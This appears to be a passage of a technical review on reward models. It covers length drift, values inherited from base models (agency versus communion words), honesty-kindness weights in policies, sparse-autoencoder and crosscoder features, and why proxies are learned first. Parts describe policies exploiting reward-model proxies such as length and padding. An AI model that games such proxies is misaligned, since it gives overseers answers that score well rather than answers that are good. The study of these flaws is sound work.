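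Another way to limit drift is to keep training the evaluator. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learned a reward from examples of expert writing instead of preference pairs, by training an evaluator to distinguish the experts' answers from the policy's. Average answer length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the evaluator was frozen, but only from 553 to 648 when it kept training alongside the policy. Continued training on the policy's overlong answers as examples of non-expert writing can teach the evaluator to stop rewarding them. The evaluator may still use length, though, because penalising answers that are longer than the experts' would limit the policy's answer length just as well.

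## Values that reward models inherit from their base models

Preference pairs can teach a reward model to favour long answers, but the model also starts with what it learned earlier as an ordinary language model, called the base model. As Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, only its new output layer starts with random values. If two base models have learned different things about what people value, their reward models could weigh the same consideration differently even after training on identical pairs.

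### A score for every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary is all the tokens it can read. Google's Gemma 2 models have about 256,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000. The researchers paired the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with every token as the answer, then sorted the tokens by the reward model's score.

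Only the answer changes, so this is an intervention on the input. Using ranks also avoids the problem of scores growing during training, but a word can drop in rank merely because other words rose.

One developer built two of the models, one on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma model scored "LOVE" highest. The Llama model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36 points, with "LOVE" close behind at 3.25. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, perhaps because those words appear mostly in the rejected answers of training pairs about harmful content. A regression on a prepared list of considerations would probably not have revealed these low scores.

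In the search, common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "greatest thing" question, this was true of eight of the ten reward models tested, and of five after the team allowed for how positive each word was. Christian and colleagues suspect that the reward models inherited this tendency from their base models, which were originally trained to predict likely text.

### Agency and communion

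For a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used two groups of words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. Agency words concern a person's own goals, such as freedom, success and ability. Communion words concern relationships, such as love, family and friendship. The team recorded the median rank of each group in ten public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

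When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. These differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma models had 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

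When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The scores must therefore depend partly on how well the words answer the question, because a Llama model that favored agency words regardless of the question would have ranked them higher here too. The results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. Llama models ranked words about authority higher for both kinds of question, and Gemma models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. Those differences may have more to do with the words themselves than with what the models treat as good.

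Public models also differ in their developers, sizes and training data. In the 2025 study, the choice of base model by itself accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how closely two models' rankings agreed. When Christian and colleagues added the models' positions on a benchmark to the regression, those positions accounted for most of what the base model had explained, leaving it only a small effect. Comparing finished public models therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the base.

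### The difference before preference training

If the difference comes from the base models, it should be visible in them before they become reward models. Christian and colleagues measured how probable a small Gemma model and a small Llama model each made 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The same pattern appeared, including the reversal for the worst thing. The companies had already tuned these models to follow instructions, which usually involves some preference training, so the team repeated the test on the versions from before that tuning and found the same pattern.

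They also looked for the largest differences between the two models without choosing any words in advance. For this they treated Llama as though someone had trained it from Gemma on some reward, and estimated that reward with the implied score from the experiments on self-labelling. The log ratio in that score gives absurd prominence to tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the team weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

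weighted score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Suppose Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5. The weighted score is 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48. A scrap of code with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸ has a much larger log ratio, 9.2, but its weighted score is practically zero.

To check the measure, the team trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten. Between the ordinary small models, "Freedom" scored highest, a piece of formatting scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

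However, a word's probability is different from a reward. The reward model's output layer is random before training, so its scores mean very little. The model does inherit internal states in which "freedom" may be closer to good answers than "love" is, or the reverse. Training on preference pairs then fits a scoring rule that uses those states.

### Identical training on different bases

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. In the main runs, they made two passes over about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, in batches of 16. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, ran the token search on each, and tracked the median ranks of agency and communion words for the "greatest thing" question.

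The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four as both models moved towards each other. The Gemma model raised the ranks of agency words such as "choice" and lowered those of communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The ranks levelled off about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

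By the first checkpoint, each model had already seen 16,000 pairs, about a fifth of the data. The curves therefore can't show the gap at the start of training, and it may have widened during those first 1,000 steps as the random output layer was trained. Checkpoints at steps 10, 30, 100 and 300 would show how the gap changed in this period. The evidence that the difference existed before training on the preference data comes from the base models' word probabilities.

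The two reward models learned from the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain why they differ. But the gap measures only how much the models disagree, so if Llama and Gemma had both inherited the same excessive weight on some value, the gap would be zero and the method would miss it. A closed gap also wouldn't show that either model matched the people who labelled the data.

### How much preference data it takes

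More data reduced the inherited difference. The team trained further pairs of models on subsets of a larger collection, Unified Feedback, and compared the final checkpoints.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still present, generally smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Qwen and Llama | Up to 106,000 | Still present |
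| Llama and Gemma, regularised | More than 630,000 | Large |

Christian and colleagues conclude that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Which collection the pairs came from mattered little. Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, favoured communion even more than Gemma did. In the Skywork run, the gap between Qwen and the other two did not narrow and may have widened. The figure of 100,000 is therefore specific to Llama and Gemma and to one pair of values.

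The regularised models in the last row are the ones that had put "LOVE" and "freedom" first. Yang and colleagues had kept the base model's original output layer alongside the new one and trained both together:

total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

The second term preserves the network's ability to write text, which limits how far training can distort its internal states. With 400,000 pairs, adding this term raised accuracy only from 72.1 to 73.2 per cent on held-out pairs from the same source, but from 73.4 to 79.8 per cent on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Preserving the base model's knowledge evidently helps a reward model judge unfamiliar answers. It may also preserve the base model's leanings, but no one has compared the agency and communion gap with and without the extra term on the same data.

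A reward model relies partly on its base model's knowledge. When Yang and colleagues froze the base network and trained only a new output network on top, the resulting model still ranked 63.8 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly. The frozen network was a Gemma model that Google had already tuned to follow instructions, so much of this accuracy came from features learned before the reward model was trained.

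One-word answers are a narrow test. People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and how a reward model ranks "love" and "freedom" is weak evidence of how it would judge two pages of career advice. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns. Fein and colleagues provide some evidence from ordinary answers, finding that finished reward models gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled particular language models' writing. Removing a single direction from the internal state had reduced the preference for length, but it worked poorly against this bias.

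The models in the controlled runs were also small, at two and three billion parameters. Their curves come from one question. The public reward models had up to 27 billion parameters and differed in the same direction, so the effect isn't confined to small models. It is unknown how the amount of data needed grows with model size.

### Honesty and kindness in policies

A second line of work tracks the values of policies during preference training. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses a model of human politeness from psychology. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues developed that model in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (2020) to explain what people say when, for example, a friend asks about a bad poem.

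In this model, a speaker weighs three utilities. Informational utility is high when the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion. Social utility is high when the listener comes away believing that the work was good. Presentational utility is high when the listener forms the intended impression of the speaker, for instance as someone who cares about both honesty and kindness. For a remark u and a true rating s,

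U(u) = w₁ × log P(listener infers s from u) + w₂ × (rating the listener expects after u) + w₃ × log P(listener infers φ from u)

where φ is the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The speaker chooses a remark with probability proportional to e raised to αU, so a larger α means more consistent choices.

Suppose a cake deserves one star out of five. The table leaves out presentational utility and uses invented figures for what the listener infers. The last three columns give the total for different weights on information and kindness.

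| Remark | Chance that the listener infers one star | Rating the listener expects | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 0.30 | 2.3 | −0.50 | 0.55 | 1.60 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.01 | 4.8 | −2.72 | 0.10 | 2.92 |

When asked about a bad cake, a speaker who mostly values honesty says it was terrible, one who mostly values kindness says it was amazing, and one who balances both values gives a hedged answer. Researchers can therefore estimate how much weight a speaker gives to honesty and kindness from the remarks the speaker chooses.

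Murthy and colleagues tested policies at evenly spaced checkpoints of eight training runs, which covered every combination of two base models (Qwen with seven billion parameters and Llama with eight billion), two preference datasets and two training methods. At each checkpoint, the policy read short stories about cakes, poems and presentations, with the speaker's opinion given in stars, and picked one of eight remarks. In a separate task, it answered yes or no to whether each remark fitted each rating. Without this second task, a policy that first took "good" to mean three stars and later four would seem to have changed its values. The team then estimated the three weights, which add up to 1, along with φ and α.

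The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset that stresses truthfulness and following instructions, increased the weight on information, while training on a dataset that stresses harmlessness increased the weight on kindness. But with either dataset and either method, Qwen still put more weight on information and less on self-presentation than Llama did. The projected mix φ was a partial exception, since one of the methods brought it to about 0.7 in all four of its runs.

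These weights describe how a policy chooses among remarks, not how an evaluator scores them. The CoinRun agent's policy and critic relied on different things, and a chatbot and its reward model could too. The study supports the work on reward models only by showing a similar course of events in a different kind of network. Each policy was also trained for a full pass to imitate the preferred answers before the first checkpoint, so the curves omit an early stage that may already have brought the base models closer together.

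The fitted weights depend on which utilities the formula includes, just as regression weights depend on which considerations are listed. When Yoon and colleagues asked people to be both informative and kind, the estimated weights were 0.36 on information and 0.11 on kindness in a formula that also included self-presentation. Without self-presentation, the weights became 0.54 and 0.46, although the share of variance explained fell only from 97 to 92 per cent. Three utilities that describe people well may also omit something needed to describe a language model.

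### Starting weights and flat curves

AlphaZero's value function started from random parameters and KnightCap's positional weights started at zero, so the weights that appeared later came from training. A reward model's early weights may instead come from its base model, so a weight on length or agency at the first checkpoint is not evidence that it came from the preference data. To separate the two sources, researchers can train several base models on the same pairs, or train one base model on pairs with shuffled labels and see which preferences still appear.

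Because of inheritance, a level curve can also mean that a reward model is still learning but that little of what it learns affects the words being tracked. In the Skywork runs, the ranks of agency and communion words settled before the models had seen every training pair once, which took about 4,800 steps. Other words kept moving. At step 4,000, the Llama model's ranking of all tokens had a correlation of about 0.75 with its final ranking, on a measure that compares the order of every pair of tokens. This means that about one pair of tokens in eight still changed order after that step.

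The Skywork run stopped narrowing the gap after roughly 50,000 pairs, but the run with 106,000 pairs from the other collection nearly closed it, so the plateau did not predict the effect of more data. The collections may differ in some way that matters here, or the settings may have made later training steps too small to have much effect.

Preference training can also leave a value unchanged because the preferred and rejected answers don't differ on it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that policies took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Training the policies to imitate example answers changed their stances quickly. For one Llama model, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, most of it in the first tenth of that stage. Subsequent training on two popular preference datasets changed the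 stances much less, and many barely changed at all. The team found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took the same stance and differed in style.

Bhatia and colleagues then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, support on immigration rose by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive. When the preferred answers were opposed, the policy moved only part of the way towards opposition. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises a reward model's score while penalising distance from the starting policy, hardly changed the stances in either direction. Weakening the penalty produced larger changes. So the curves could stay flat because the pairs didn't differ on the value, or because the training method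 kept the policy close to its starting point.

Training data with plenty of contrast can still preserve a model's starting preference if the data are evenly balanced. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, made eleven versions of a Llama model whose answers to survey questions ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each version further on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. Imitation training on a roughly even mixture brought every version close to the middle. With DPO, an even mixture left each version near where it had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance.

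The loss function explains why. DPO scores an answer by how much its probability has changed since the start of training. If half the labels favour answer A and half favour answer B, the loss is lowest when neither has gained on the other, which means keeping the original preference. For a policy that starts out 99 times as likely to give A as B, the share of labels that must favour B before the two become equally likely is

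sigmoid(β × log 99)

or about 61 per cent when β is 0.1, a common setting.

An ordinary reward model has no such anchor. When labels are evenly split, its loss is lowest if the two answers get equal scores, whatever the base model preferred. If people had often chosen between answers that differed only in agency and communion, enough training should have brought the Llama and Gemma models to the same scores. The most likely reason a gap remained is that few pairs posed this choice, so the scores still depended on the inherited internal states. One could test this by adding a few thousand pairs that set agency against communion, with the same labels for both models, to a run that has already levelled off. If the gap then closed, it had persisted because there were too few relevant comparisons, not because of a limit on what the reward model could learn.

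## Named features read from inside a reward model

A reward model's score depends on internal states, some of them inherited from its base model. Token search and rewriting probe those states only from outside, by changing the answer and recording the score. Other researchers have broken the score down inside the network into rated qualities such as helpfulness, features that an algorithm finds in the network's activity, or the contributions of single layers. They have mostly studied finished models. Tracking the same parts across checkpoints raises additional problems.

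### Scores built from rated qualities

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, one of the two models Nadaf examined. Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted to use information that is lost when ratings are reduced to preference pairs. If people rate answers from 1 to 5, a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

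The team took an ordinary reward model with eight billion parameters and froze it. They fitted one linear output on top of it for each of 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, using ratings from eight datasets. They then trained a small network, the gate, on preference pairs. The gate uses the prompt to assign each objective a weight in the score, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1.

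Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the team corrected each of them:

adjusted rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating

They chose λ separately for each objective, so that the adjusted ratings were uncorrelated with verbosity in a reference dataset. The score is the sum of the adjusted ratings, each multiplied by its share. The table shows the calculation for an invented answer to a maths question, with a verbosity rating of 0.5 and only three objectives.

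| Objective | Rating | λ | Adjusted rating | Share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Safety | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The score is 0.56, and correctness supplies nearly two thirds of it.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, while the reward model it is built on scored 83.6. Some of the gain may come from the extra training data rather than from the named parts, and accuracy doesn't show whether the "helpfulness" output still relies on length. The correction only removes a correlation pooled over one dataset, and Lamparth and colleagues showed that pooled correlations can be misleading.

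Changes in ArmoRM's gate are easier to track because the network underneath is frozen, so the 19 outputs keep their meaning while the gate trains for 10,000 steps. Saved copies of the gate would show how each output's share shifted, but not how the network came to represent helpfulness or length, because it had already finished its own preference training.

### Sparse features with labels

Ratings are expensive and cover only the qualities that somebody thought to rate. A sparse autoencoder finds parts without them. It takes an internal state x, whose numbers rarely mean anything one by one, and computes

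z = TopK(E(x − b)), then x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of learned numbers, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt state x̂ as close as possible to x. Each state is represented by a few active features from a very long list. A person or a language model can label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM from such features. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded the layers above it, and computed the score as

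score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The team trained the weights and the layers below the autoencoder on about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the autoencoder fixed. GPT-4o then labelled the features.

| Feature | GPT-4o's label | Weight | Some texts that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A worked sum, advice on reusable code |
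| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | A warning about requests for private data, an offer to answer more questions |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about nationalities, advice on living under aliases |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Card theft services, advice on deleting evidence |

If an answer activated feature 58353 at 1,000 and feature 13950 at 500 (invented figures), the first would add 0.80 points and the second would subtract 0.41.

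The feature labels are less certain than the arithmetic. One text that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was a stock closing line inviting further questions. If the feature responded partly to polite closings, it would be rewarding a proxy despite its label. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's "coin" feature may have depended on the wall.

On RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, this version of SARM scored 73.6, while a Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters scored 71.8. Replacing SARM's trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered its score to 68.4. Building the score from sparse features therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

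To test whether they could control the scores, the team found the feature most associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers. Some change was guaranteed, because the score is a weighted sum and changing a weight changes the score wherever the feature is active. The test also shows that the feature was active mainly on good answers to safety questions. It doesn't show that making an answer safer would activate the feature.

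### Safety features in an ordinary reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, left the reward model's design alone. They trained two Llama reward models, with one and three billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety pairs, then fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to their activity. Each feature got a score for how well it separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones:

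s = (A_chosen − A_rejected) / (A_chosen + A_rejected + C)

A is the feature's total activation over all answers of that kind, and C is the average total for a feature. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 0.02, so C keeps rare features from filling the top of the list.

GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32 that got the highest rating. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80 per cent of the time and never differed by more than two points out of five.

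A label can be wrong despite agreement about relevance. The top feature, number 1472, scored +0.59, so it was much more active in the preferred answers, but GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. The feature may respond to answers that name such material in order to refuse it. If so, anyone who relied on the label would wrongly expect the feature to be more active in the rejected answers.

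For their main test, Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to find the training pairs most useful for learning about safety. They reversed the labels of those pairs and trained a new reward model. The table gives RewardBench scores for the smaller model with 5 per cent of the labels reversed.

| How the team chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
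| By the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing the pairs selected using the features lowered safety performance but not chat performance. Removing the 4 per cent of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety performance from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. The features can evidently be used to identify the pairs that matter for safety. But because the test changes only the data, it doesn't establish that the reward model relies on any of these features. Using a separate safety classifier might have led to much the same selection.

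### Attribution and patching in reward-lens

Nadaf's library, reward-lens, splits the score among the network's own components, so it requires neither ratings nor an autoencoder. Each layer has two components, an attention block that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. The last-layer component that had Skywork's largest attribution, but almost no effect when Nadaf patched it, was a feed-forward block. In both Skywork and ArmoRM, the last feed-forward block was among the top ten contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each quality tested.

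That pair of answers was about helpfulness, and its three largest patching effects, 6 to 30 points, came from the first two layers. On a pair about correctness, attention blocks in the middle layers had the largest effects, at 13 to 16 points. The table lists the rank correlations between the sizes of attributions and patching effects for each quality, and each cell comes from one pair.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety |
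|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.45 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| ArmoRM | −0.28 | +0.13 | +0.08 |

Nadaf explains the gap by redundancy, saying that other parts of the network can compensate for the loss of a late block but not an early one. This can't be right for the last feed-forward block, because nothing runs after it to compensate. Replacing that block's output at the last token should change the score by roughly the block's attribution.

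A more likely cause is how the library aligns two answers of different lengths. It copies activity position by position and stops at the end of the shorter answer. If the better answer is longer, its last token is never replaced. The model computes the score only from the activity at that token, so patching the last block would then have no effect. Repeating the test on answers of equal length would show how much of the gap remains.

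The large early effects are also suspect. On helpfulness pairs, the average gap between the better and the worse answer was 6.4 points, so an effect of 30 is nearly five times the preference it should explain. Copying by position gives the network first-layer activity that belongs to different words, so some of the drop probably comes from later layers receiving incoherent input rather than from the loss of a reason to prefer the answer. The library can flag patched states that are far from normal ones, which would help to distinguish these two causes.

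Some of the disagreement would remain after these repairs, because attribution counts only what a component writes at the last token, while patching replaces the component's activity across the whole answer.

The split is also inexact, because the network rescales its final state before the last step by a factor that depends on all the components together, and the library omits this factor from the individual contributions. For ArmoRM, the library averages the 19 objectives and leaves out the gate, so those results describe an average objective rather than ArmoRM's score.

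Nadaf also compared internal states for contrasting answers to look for directions that represent concepts. Adding Skywork's "verbosity" direction raised the score by 0.91 points per unit, and adding "confidence" raised it by 0.77. But Skywork's score fell when the text itself was longer or more confident. Those text tests used only three pairs for length and two for confidence, so their results may be wrong. Still, adding the "hedging" direction also raised the score, by 0.71, although hedging is roughly the opposite of confidence. The directions probably share something the model rewards that their names don't describe.

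### Explanations tested by adding and removing

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes features in words and tests each description by editing the text. Its language model reads a prompt and two answers and suggests which property raised the higher-scoring answer's score, such as breaking a process into ordered steps. Another language model adds that property to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the property raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

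Requiring both tests helps guard against a rewriting model that tidies everything it rewrites. Such a model would tend to raise the score each time, so it would pass the first test and fail the second.

The team also used the results to train the system, with DPO, to prefer explanations that had passed both tests over ones that hadn't. The table gives success rates for a reward model built on Llama 3, using 300 new pairs with three explanations each.

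| Source of the explanations | Adding works | Removing works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer before DPO | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| RewardExplainer after DPO | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helps, but over half of the explanations still fail at least one test. GPT-4o's explanations fail almost two thirds of the time, which is a reason to be wary of labels it wrote for SARM and SAFER without this kind of test.

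The team picked out six suspicious preferences from the explanations for another reward model, including preferences for padding, polished wording and restating the user's own details. They added these features to rejected answers and used the resulting pairs for further training. The Llama-based model's score rose from 70.2 to 77.8 on a benchmark of answers that exploit reward models' weaknesses. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8, so about 60 per cent of the gain came from extra training of any kind.

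Explanations in words make changes easier to track, since "adds padding" means the same thing at every checkpoint. But explanations drawn from one checkpoint would miss any preference that had disappeared before it.

### Labels that keep their meaning

Features inside a network lack this stability. SARM's autoencoder stays fixed, but training changes the layers that feed it. Feature 60427 could respond to one kind of text after 100 steps and another after 400, with the same number and label. GPT-4o labelled the features of the finished model, so those labels may not fit earlier checkpoints. One could check whether they fit by collecting the texts that most activate each feature at each checkpoint.

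*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by freezing the whole language model, so the feature directions keep their meaning throughout training. The method selects 256 directions that separate good answers from bad ones, measures how far the model's internal state for each answer points along them, and trains only a small network on these measurements. But the small network has a hidden layer, so no single number is a feature's weight. The frozen language model also can't develop a better representation of helpfulness during training, which is one of the changes that tracking should reveal.

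The alternative is to let the network change and match its features afterwards. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint makes this hard, because each autoencoder numbers its features differently. Autoencoders with different random starting points also learn partly different features, as *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a feature that seems to vanish between two checkpoints may be one that the second autoencoder didn't find.

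### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a single autoencoder for several layers or models at once, in what they called a preliminary note. To apply it to checkpoints, one gives the same text to all of them, collects their internal states x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes one shared list of features:

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b), where ReLU sets negative entries to zero

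Each checkpoint t has its own table D for rebuilding its state, x̂ₜ = Dₜz + bₜ. Training minimises

sum over checkpoints of ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + sum over features of zᵢ × (‖dᵢ at checkpoint 1‖ + ‖dᵢ at checkpoint 2‖ + …)

where dᵢ is feature i's direction and the double bars mean length. The second part makes long directions costly, so a feature's direction shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint that doesn't need it. Two checkpoints share a feature if it responds to the same texts in both, even if its direction has drifted.

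Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this for language models by training crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. They studied how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much removing a given feature would change the model's preference for the right verb, then expressed the three effects as shares. These are some features of Pythia's one-billion-parameter model.

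| What the feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The first and third rows resemble a proxy giving way to an intended factor, since a spelling cue weakens as a feature for plural people appears. But the shares in each row compare one feature with itself at other times, so they can't show which of two features matters more. The team also estimated the effects with integrated gradients, the method from the CoinRun study, rather than measuring each one directly.

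### What a reward model would add

In a reward model, a crosscoder could give each feature a weight at every checkpoint. The score is w·h + b, so feature i contributes zᵢ × (w·dᵢ), and its weight is w·dᵢ. Both w and dᵢ change during training, and the change in weight splits into three parts:

Δ(w·dᵢ) = w·Δdᵢ + Δw·dᵢ + Δw·Δdᵢ

For example, if dᵢ grows from 2 to 3 and w from 0.5 to 0.8, the weight rises from 1.0 to 2.4. Of that 1.4 increase, 0.5 comes from the stronger feature, 0.6 from the change in the output layer, and 0.3 from the interaction between the two.

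He, Shen and colleagues gave Pythia a phrase beginning "The keys to the cabinet", which needs the verb "are". After 1,000 training steps, the model's own output layer ranked "is" above "are", but the finished model's output layer, applied to the same internal state, ranked "are" higher. In small models trained from scratch, raising the learning rate of the output layer alone closed such gaps sooner.

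A reward model's output layer starts with random values, so a similar delay seems likely. An early checkpoint might already represent the quality of an argument while its score still followed length. Applying a later checkpoint's output layer to the early checkpoint's internal states would test this with little compute.

*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, warns that a crosscoder feature can look specific to one condition when training has merely suppressed a shared direction elsewhere or split one mechanism among several features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to several unrelated things. In a study of proxies, features that exist only at late checkpoints would be the most interesting to find, but also the most likely to be artefacts or hard to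 label. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, keep features matched in another way, by training one autoencoder on the original model and then continuing to train it as the model changes.

A search of papers published since June 2025 found no study that applied sparse autoencoders or crosscoders to a series of reward-model checkpoints. Among the closest work, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trains autoencoders on reward models to detect unstable preferences, but doesn't follow a training run. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with its tuned versions, but the tuned versions are policies, not reward models. Nadaf proposes running a fixed set of tests at regular intervals during training, but leaves this to future work.

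The checkpoints for a first study are easy to produce. Shi and colleagues saved their reward models every 100 steps, or about eight times per run, but analysed only the checkpoint that did best in validation. A crosscoder trained on all of a run's checkpoints could show when each safety feature gained its weight. Testing whether the scores relied on a feature would still require removing it at each checkpoint and editing the property it is named after in a fixed set of answers.

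## Why crude considerations are learned first and when they give way

AlphaZero's value estimate came to depend on material before king safety, and in Pythia a spelling cue weakened as a feature for plural people appeared. Much of this order comes from the loss that training minimises. In a reward model simple enough to work through by hand, the loss determines how fast the model learns a proxy, which training pairs can weaken that proxy, and how much of it remains at the end of training.

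### How much each pair teaches

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of considerations, and write Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for how much more of each the preferred answer has than the rejected one. The preferred answer's lead, called the margin, is

m = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

The loss on the pair is −log sigmoid(m). Its slope with respect to m is −(1 − sigmoid(m)), which equals −sigmoid(−m), and m changes by Δⱼ when wⱼ changes by one. Training moves each weight against the slope, so

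change in wⱼ = step size × sigmoid(−m) × Δⱼ

A pair's pull on a weight is therefore the pair's difference in that weight's consideration, multiplied by a factor that all the considerations share. The factor is 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Once length alone has given a pair a margin of 4, that pair pulls on every other weight about 1/28 as strongly as it did at the start, even if those weights are still zero.

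The factor approaches 1 on pairs that the model confidently ranks opposite to their labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining. The hard examples include pairs that annotators mislabelled.

### A proxy that fails in one pair in ten

In a hypothetical set of 100 essay pairs, the better-argued essay always wins and the longer essay wins in 90. The essays in each pair differ by 1 in length but by only 0.25 in argument, because the network represents arguments weakly at first. When both weights are zero, each pair's pull is scaled by 0.5. The total pull on the length weight is 0.5 × (90 − 10) = 40, and the total pull on the argument weight is 0.5 × 100 × 0.25 = 12.5, so the length weight grows faster at first.

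*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for a simplified network. The proxy grows faster at first if its strength multiplied by (2α − 1) exceeds the intended factor's strength, where α is how often the proxy agrees with the label. Here the two values are 0.8 and 0.25, so the condition holds.

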